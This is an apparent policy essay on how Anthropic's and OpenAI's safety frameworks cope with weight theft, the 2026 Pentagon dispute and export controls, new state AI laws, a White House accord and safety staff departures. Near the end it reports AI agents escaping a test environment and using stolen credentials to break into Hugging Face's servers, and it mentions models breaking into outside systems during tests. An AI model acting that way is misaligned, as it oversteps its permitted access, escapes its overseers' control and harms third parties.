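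In the February report, Anthropic lists ten notable security controls, all of which serve to prevent, slow or detect a theft. For example, limits on outgoing data make files of several terabytes slower to copy and the copying easier to notice. Anthropic says its program also includes measures to contain and repair incidents, but its safety framework has no procedure for a theft that succeeds.

Some general rules would still apply. If an employee reports a breach of the policy and Anthropic confirms that it involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly tell the board and may tell the public. But a theft by a state or a sophisticated insider might not breach the policy, because Anthropic never promised to stop those attackers. New laws set deadlines for reporting some incidents to regulators, but the company would still have to decide what to do next.

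Anthropic would also have to reconsider the risk in its next Risk Report, which could be up to six months away. The policy requires faster updates for certain new models, but not for the theft of an old one. The company has revised an estimate after a failure before. When it discovered the gap in its biological weapons filters, it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It made that correction in August, four months after the gap closed.

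Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's table of requirements covers withdrawing a model after a theft. Withdrawal would not affect the stolen copy, but it could still be useful because someone who holds the weights can study them unmonitored for weaknesses, some of which might also exist in the version the company still offers to customers. The company would then have to choose between changing that version, restricting it and leaving it in place.

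Both companies promise some help for defenders. OpenAI plans to contribute to cyberdefense tools when a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity, and to pandemic preparedness when one reaches the Critical level for biology. Anthropic plans to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to novel biological threats. These promises depend on a model's capabilities, regardless of who has it. After a theft, defenders would urgently need to know which capabilities the thief had gained and which software to repair first, but neither framework requires the company to tell them.

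A theft could make it easier to justify weaker safeguards. Anthropic's definition of a marginal risk argument includes the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose, and a stolen copy running without filters could count as one of those systems. Anthropic could fairly reply that a loss it failed to prevent was avoidable, but the policy does not rule out counting the stolen copy. A rule barring companies from counting their own lost weights as background risk would close this gap.

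Companies have good reasons to write more about prevention than response. Nobody can take back published weights, and a detailed response plan could help an attacker, so companies may have plans that they keep private. But without helping a thief, a company could publish who would decide whether to withdraw a stolen model, how soon it would warn the government and the makers of vulnerable software, and when it would tell the public.

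## A government punishes or restricts a developer

A government can override a developer's decisions about a model by changing the terms on which the company may sell or release it. In 2026, two US departments did this to Anthropic in opposite directions. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, punished the company for keeping two limits on military use of its Claude models. Less than four months later, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models because it feared that foreign intelligence services would misuse them.

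### The demand for all lawful uses

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With these prohibitions in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

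That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

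Amodei refused on February 26. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Four orders and two courts

The government's response consisted of four separate orders, which differ in reach and in how they have fared in court.

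| Order | What it did | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's post of February 27 | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked it on August 27 |
| Hegseth's post of the same day | Barred military contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic | Lin blocked it on August 27 |
| Designation under a 2010 procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin set it aside on August 27 |
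| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's systems, including its use there by contractors | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on September 25, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work, but other agencies may use it. MeriTalk described a similar division after preliminary rulings in the spring, when defense contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

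The Pentagon's reasons appear mainly in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary of war. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, that it insisted on terms stricter than the law, and that it had become hostile through the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

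Lin found that the evidence contradicted the memo. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it runs on the Pentagon's systems, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a hearing first. She also ruled that the 2010 law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", did not cover the company.

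The 2018 law has a broader definition, which covers manipulation of a product by any person. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the 2–1 majority opinion upholding the designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have no remote off switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that neighboring words such as "sabotage" limit the law to deceptive and subversive acts, and that it does not apply to a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

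The different definitions explain much of the split between the courts, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. But the judges do disagree about motive. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for its speech, while the majority found that the Pentagon excluded the company because it refused a contract term. Anthropic's petition of October 13 warns that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day that it probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

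### Who should limit a state's use of AI

The government's basic argument is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk for the military even if it means no harm. Katsas shared this concern, warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Michael also testified that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander in combat can't wait for a supplier to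 approve a request.

The Pentagon added that the two limits were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered these uses. Anthropic replied that surveillance law was written before AI could analyze so much information about so many people. An activity could therefore be legal only because legislators had not foreseen it. The Pentagon's argument somewhat weakens its own case, since a ban on things the military may not do anyway would hardly restrict it.

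Anthropic's best reply is that a company can decline to sell something without taking control of the military. Its limits were purely contractual, and it could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, as Lin acknowledged. The accountability argument justifies switching, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for non-military work. The argument would be stronger if every capable developer imposed the same limits, because a few companies could then decide which lawful policies a government could carry out.

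### How rivals responded

This was not the situation in 2026. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. According to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands. OpenAI announced its agreement around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" reportedly included in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor during a dispute, so the memo is weak evidence of what that layer does. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

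Anthropic's refusal probably affected which company supplied the Pentagon more than what the Pentagon could do, because rivals were willing to take its place. Two days earlier, Anthropic had used similar reasoning to drop its promise to pause, but it still refused the Pentagon. One difference is that a long pause could have made Anthropic fall behind the frontier, while the Pentagon's measures mainly threatened its revenue. Anthropic estimated that the measures before Lin would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took effect, which is less than it took in during the third quarter alone. Another difference is that a refusal can keep a company from taking part in something it considers wrong, even if it prevents nothing, whereas Anthropic judged a pause by its effect on total risk.

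In her dissent, Henderson warned that the supplier replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If the ruling stands, a company that shares Anthropic's objections has a reason to keep quiet about them.

### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring the models, or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. The law firm calls this an unprecedented use of export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic went further than the letter required and switched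 off both models for all customers. Presumably it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

The government did not publish the letter at the time, and accounts of its reasons differ. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said the government was concerned about reported jailbreaks. Kim (2026) writes in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* that Reuters obtained the letter and reported that Lutnick cited possible use of the model by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Both accounts may be right, since a foreign intelligence service could use a jailbreak to get past the model's filters.

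About two weeks later, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, saying "appropriate safeguards" were in place. On June 30, 18 days after imposing the license requirement, he dropped it for both model families, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* argued after the partial easing that Lutnick had done little to settle whether export controls are a suitable tool for this, and a developer cannot rule out another such letter.

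The government was pursuing several policies at once. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May the government defended the Pentagon's designation in court while trying to adopt Mythos for cyberdefense. A plan that treats the government as a single actor with one demand would not have fit the events of these months.

### What the safety frameworks provide

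The two limits that Anthropic defended were among its firmest in 2026, but they were in its contracts and were never part of its safety framework. Version 3.4 of the framework covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilization of global systems, and leaves other concerns to Anthropic's usage policy and research. Anthropic could therefore have accepted the Pentagon's terms in full without breaking the framework.

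One of the framework's thresholds overlaps slightly with this case. It concerns AI systems with wide access and enough independence to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this could eventually apply to systems inside governments, and an autonomous weapons system might qualify. Anthropic's plan for this threshold is to describe the models, its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports, but it does not promise to withhold a model from a government.

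A state might demand weaker protection against biological weapons, which both frameworks cover. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections, but these include exemptions from the filters for trusted users. In Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, the monitoring already cannot block an answer, and Anthropic cannot see the risk scores that the monitoring records. Anthropic could therefore loosen the safeguards on a government's use considerably and still argue that it was keeping its promise. OpenAI's adjustment clause would not help a government, because a state's demand does not trigger it. OpenAI's executives would still have to judge the safeguards on a High-level model sufficient, though this might be easier if they regarded the state as a trusted user.

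A state could also take control of a model. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came close to this, and neither framework appears to have a procedure for it. The companies' security rules are meant to prevent theft, which doesn't include a lawful order. Once a state runs its own copy, the developer's monitoring and account bans stop working, much as they would after a leak, although the state may add its own protections. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 that an American official would make such a threat, but it has revised its framework four times since the threat, most recently eight days after the export controls ended, so the continued gap is harder to excuse.

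A blocked release seems the easiest case for a safety framework, since neither company has promised to release anything. The June letter is harder because it also covered foreign employees, who might include people who test or monitor the restricted models, and Anthropic's framework does not provide for losing them suddenly. The shutdown also affected customers who may have been using the models for defense, the purpose for which Anthropic first offered Mythos to outsiders in April.

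The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates another problem for companies that sell to the Pentagon. If manipulation needs no bad motive, a developer that retrains its next model to refuse dangerous requests might fit the definition, because it is removing a function from the product. The majority decided a case about a refused contract term, and a court might treat a misuse safeguard differently. But the government has already used a model's refusals as evidence. In its briefs to Lin, it repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious.

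## The law starts to enforce the frameworks

Companies wrote the first safety frameworks as voluntary policies. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law does not set its own limit on how dangerous a model may be, so how much it requires of each company depends mostly on what that company chose to write.

### How SB 53 turns a policy into a duty

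The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

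A large developer has six main duties:

1. It must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of unreleased weights, outside assessments and its response to incidents.
2. It must comply with that framework. A failure is a violation even if nobody gets hurt.
3. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
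4. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new model, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It also sends the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months.
5. It must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
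6. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, though the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model with the model's filters switched off. If the company releases a model without running the test, it breaks the law. If it then claims that it ran the test, it probably breaks the law again. But it can legally delete the promise first and then skip the test, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The company could therefore release the model before the public learns that the promise is gone.

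The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every eight minutes, so the fine alone would hardly deter a company of that size. A public finding that a company broke its safety promises might hurt it more by driving away customers and investors. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California Assembly analysis. An earlier draft also required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis, but the final law does not.

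### What SB 53 does about outside events

SB 53 has no rule about competitors. A company whose framework contains an adjustment clause complies with the framework if it uses the clause properly. Without such a clause, a company cannot defend breaking a promise by pointing to a rival's recklessness, though it can still amend the framework.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people can already find it in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot use this exception to make the marginal-risk argument that its model's instructions for making a pathogen no longer count because a rival's chatbot gives out the same ones.

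The rival may have fewer duties. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents and publish basic facts about its models but does not need a framework. The main rules don't cover a model trained with less computing power than the threshold, no matter how dangerous it is. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, which might require another law. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

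The law has a larger gap on theft, because stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign state stole a frontier model, the law would not require the company to report it until somebody got hurt. The contractors' unauthorized use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would not seem to qualify either, since they never reached the weights and there is no evidence that anyone was harmed. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators deliberately narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. This spares the state many minor reports, but officials may not learn of an incident when a warning would be most useful.

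SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a Pentagon contract required a developer to remove a safeguard, California probably could not penalize the developer for removing it, even if the developer's framework promised to keep it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

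New York and Illinois borrowed much of California's approach. The European Union's Code of Practice is instead a voluntary way for companies to meet binding duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models.

| Rules | Who is covered | What a company must do | May it relax because a rival has? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Follow its own framework, make honest statements and report incidents within 15 days | Only as far as its own framework allows |
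| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same size limits, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Much the same as in California, but report incidents within 72 hours | Apparently as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Mainly large frontier developers | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours and undergo annual audits from 2028 | Apparently as in California |
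| Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Assess risks, report on models and correct departures from the Code | OpenAI's framework for the Code has no clause that allows it |

In New York, the 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe it has, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company therefore cannot delay its report by keeping an internal investigation open. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, so New York could fill gaps without passing another law. But New York's definition of a critical safety incident has the same gap as California's for thefts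 that have not yet injured anyone.

Akerman, another law firm, points out that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its framework. Illinois adds a check by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law also regulates the auditors' access and the publication of their results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The state's emergency agency and attorney general both receive incident reports, within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

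The audit tests whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework is good. A company that promises only to take "appropriate" measures will find it easier to pass than one that makes specific promises, because specific promises contain more that an auditor can check and find wrong.

### Stronger promises or weaker wording

Legal enforcement could therefore make companies keep more of their promises but also promise less. A company that ignores a promise now risks a penalty, and one that changes a promise has to explain why, so promises should become harder to abandon quietly. But if the state may enforce every sentence, a company's lawyers have good reason to replace "will" with "may", or to leave the sentence out. SB 53 leaves room for this because it lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for most of them.

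OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows signs of both effects. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements" and leaves practices that go beyond the law to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's legal department decides which updates to the governance framework are necessary and oversees them. Material changes go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight.

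The legal document keeps most of the Preparedness Framework's definitions of danger but fewer of the requirements attached to them. Its second and third tiers for biological weapons closely match the High and Critical levels. It keeps the ban on deploying a model with unacceptable risk but leaves out the requirement for safeguards during development at the Critical level. The wording on outside experts is also weak, since it says only that OpenAI "may solicit" their views.

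In other respects the law seems to have made OpenAI promise more. The governance framework covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, though OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory. The Preparedness Framework has no High and Critical levels for it. OpenAI also promises to record the foreseeable conditions in which its case for accepting a model's risk "may no longer hold". If something materially undermines that case for a model covered by EU law, OpenAI will reassess the risk and update its report as appropriate. When it reviews the whole framework each year, it may consider incidents elsewhere in the industry. These are among the few places where a company has planned for something other than its own test results to undermine its assumptions.

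In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with California's SB 53 and continued to treat its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic removed the scaling policy's promise to pause. The law would not have prevented this even if the promise had been in the compliance framework. It would have required Anthropic to publish a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published one the same day.

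The law can still apply to a developer's voluntary policy when the developer has a separate framework for legal compliance. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company announced that it was following its voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it, California could sue over the announcement. The statute also defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general might argue that the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy both qualify, whatever the companies call them. The companies could reply that the law requires them to publish one framework and that they chose which one, and the statute does not settle the question.

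An early dispute was over the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High capability in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not applied. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

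Before SB 53, this would have been an argument about whether OpenAI had kept its word. Under SB 53 it became an allegation of lawbreaking, which gives a company a much stronger reason to read its own framework carefully before a release. But the framework's ambiguity also gave OpenAI a defense, and a company could respond to the case by making its promise either clearer or narrower. The Midas Project could not ask a court to decide which reading was right, because only the attorney general can bring a case.

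So far, the evidence suggests that the law affects where companies put their promises more than whether they make them. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave regulators a separate text and kept voluntary policies that are more ambitious. It is harder to show that lawyers weakened the wording, since Stelling and colleagues found vague commitments in frameworks written before any of these laws took effect. A minimum standard for what a framework must promise would do more to prevent weak wording than a larger fine, because a larger fine would also encourage cautious wording.

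### The White House accord

The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. Several of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

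The accord calls for four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

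The accord is firmer on outside auditors than OpenAI's governance framework. It also includes NVIDIA, which supplies chips to the whole industry. But it creates no new regulatory requirements, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the industry should police itself. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the agreement only "a start". How companies have treated earlier White House commitments is better evidence of whether they will follow the accord than the signing ceremony is.

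State law might still give the accord some indirect force. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set best practices, and SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company incorporates practices the industry agrees on. A signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could also violate the ban on misleading statements. The accord mentions that legislators might eventually turn its measures into law.

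### Amodei's proposals for a federal law

Anthropic supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Amodei no longer thinks transparency is enough. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the company had favored disclosure when nobody knew what form the risks would take, because detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. He argued that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had since made the risks clear. He now wanted regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which stops unsafe aircraft from flying.

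Under that proposal, a qualified third party would have to test models above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks. This would remove the main weakness of SB 53, which is that a company can reduce its legal duties by writing a framework that promises less.

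In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarizes them:

1. Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
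3. Companies would have to host embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety and security.

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and states could still pass stricter ones. They would apply much earlier in a model's life than SB 53, which requires a public report only at release. They would also address the competitive pressure that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause commitment, at least within the United States, because a rival could not gain an advantage by skipping the same tests.

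Anthropic's own two-week wait is a weaker version of the fourth principle, since Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The outlet attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competition. Anthropic can reasonably answer that waiting puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to wait too. Even so, the gap suggests roughly how much of his own recommendation Amodei thinks the company can follow alone. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports a larger voluntary step, moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work.

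Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, attacks Amodei's earlier proposals from September. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his plans would all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt practices it already has. He also predicts Anthropic would revise the plans once they got in its way. He would prefer that the government enforce its own rules and hold companies liable for harm, and cites an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission.

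The June essay had already asked for a government power to block releases, so Karpf goes too far when he describes Amodei as wanting the industry to regulate itself. His criticism of embedded evaluators is more convincing. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without government enforcement, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also asks who would pay them, and predicts that if they earn a fifth of what the staff around them do, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to watch.

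The November outline partly answers this objection by making the evaluators a legal requirement, but that alone does not make them independent. Illinois will face the same problem from 2028, because its developers will hire their own auditors. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning each company an auditor paid from a common fee.

A power to block models could be abused. Amodei's proposal would give the government a say over every frontier release, and Judge Lin found that this same government retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic. Amodei recognizes the danger and wants to limit the power to the four risks, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Those protections would need to be specific, because the government has already cited national security to justify action against Anthropic and could describe a future political dispute as a cybersecurity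 risk.

The proposal also has opponents who want less regulation. Parekh writes that the heads of several large AI companies welcomed the September essay within hours, but Huang disagreed and Washington dismissed the idea as a hoax. Wiley notes that the Trump administration wants a comprehensive federal law to replace differing state laws, whereas Amodei wants federal rules that states can exceed. A weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

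## Safety staff leave or are dismissed

Regulators and auditors can check whether a company follows its safety framework, but the company's own staff have to carry it out. They test the models, decide what the results mean and speak up when colleagues break the rules. If they leave or lose their jobs, the company may no longer be able to keep its promises, even though the written framework hasn't changed.

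### Who does the work

Test results depend on the evaluators' skill. A team that has just lost its most experienced testers could easily repeat the mistakes Anthropic made in its early tests.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then judge the results. Anthropic promises to maintain the officer's position. The officer approves models, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, checks major contracts against it and receives reports of breaches. But Anthropic names no deputy and sets no deadline for filling the post. Since the officer and the chief executive must both approve a Risk Report, on a strict reading none could be approved while the post was empty. Anthropic could avoid this by appointing someone the same day, because the policy sets no qualifications for the job.

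OpenAI gives the task to its Safety Advisory Group and plans for ordinary turnover. The company's leadership appoints members for one-year terms and can reappoint some of them to preserve experience. The chair, who makes the group's final decisions, is also expected to rotate. However, OpenAI sets no minimum size or quorum for the group, and the chief executive can decide without it, so an empty group would not delay a release.

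### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board can reverse its executives' decisions under the Preparedness Framework, which makes it the last internal check on a release. The events of November 2023 raised doubts about how effective that check is.

On November 17, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to quit, and perhaps join Microsoft, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. OpenAI later reported that an outside law firm had found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety.

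The crisis did not visibly delay the framework. OpenAI had announced its preparedness team three weeks before the dismissal and published the first version of the framework a month after it. Outsiders can't tell whether the text would otherwise have appeared sooner or looked different.

The lasting effect was probably to weaken the board's authority, since a director who wants to block a model today knows that staff once forced the board to back down. Employees could also use this power in favor of safety by refusing to work on a release they considered reckless. But the episode is weak evidence of how staff would react to a well-argued safety decision, because the board explained its 2023 decision poorly and many employees owned a stake in the company.

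### The Superalignment team and its 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. NBC DFW reported that the company promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years, but the original pledge covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total.

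The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, announced in May 2024 that they were leaving. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

That summer, US senators asked in a letter whether OpenAI still planned to honor the promise (US Senate, 2024). Altman answered publicly that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. The percentage was the same, but ordinary work on product safety could now count toward it. In the NBC DFW report, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, describes the outcome as OpenAI backing away from its promise. OpenAI has never published figures for the team's computing power, so nobody outside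 the company knows how much the team received or which experiments it had to drop.

The team did long-term research and did not run the tests required by the Preparedness Framework, so disbanding it left no obvious gap in those tests. The staff responsible for the framework also changed soon afterward. According to *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*, the company moved its first Head of Preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning less than a year after announcing the preparedness team. Other safety executives also left or changed roles.

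OpenAI advertised for a senior preparedness lead in December 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), the person hired will lead the technical strategy and execution of OpenAI's safety framework. The framework does not mention the post, so OpenAI could leave the post empty without breaking a written promise.

### The dismissals of October 2026

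In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was organizing an agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

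According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) adds that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct without giving details, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

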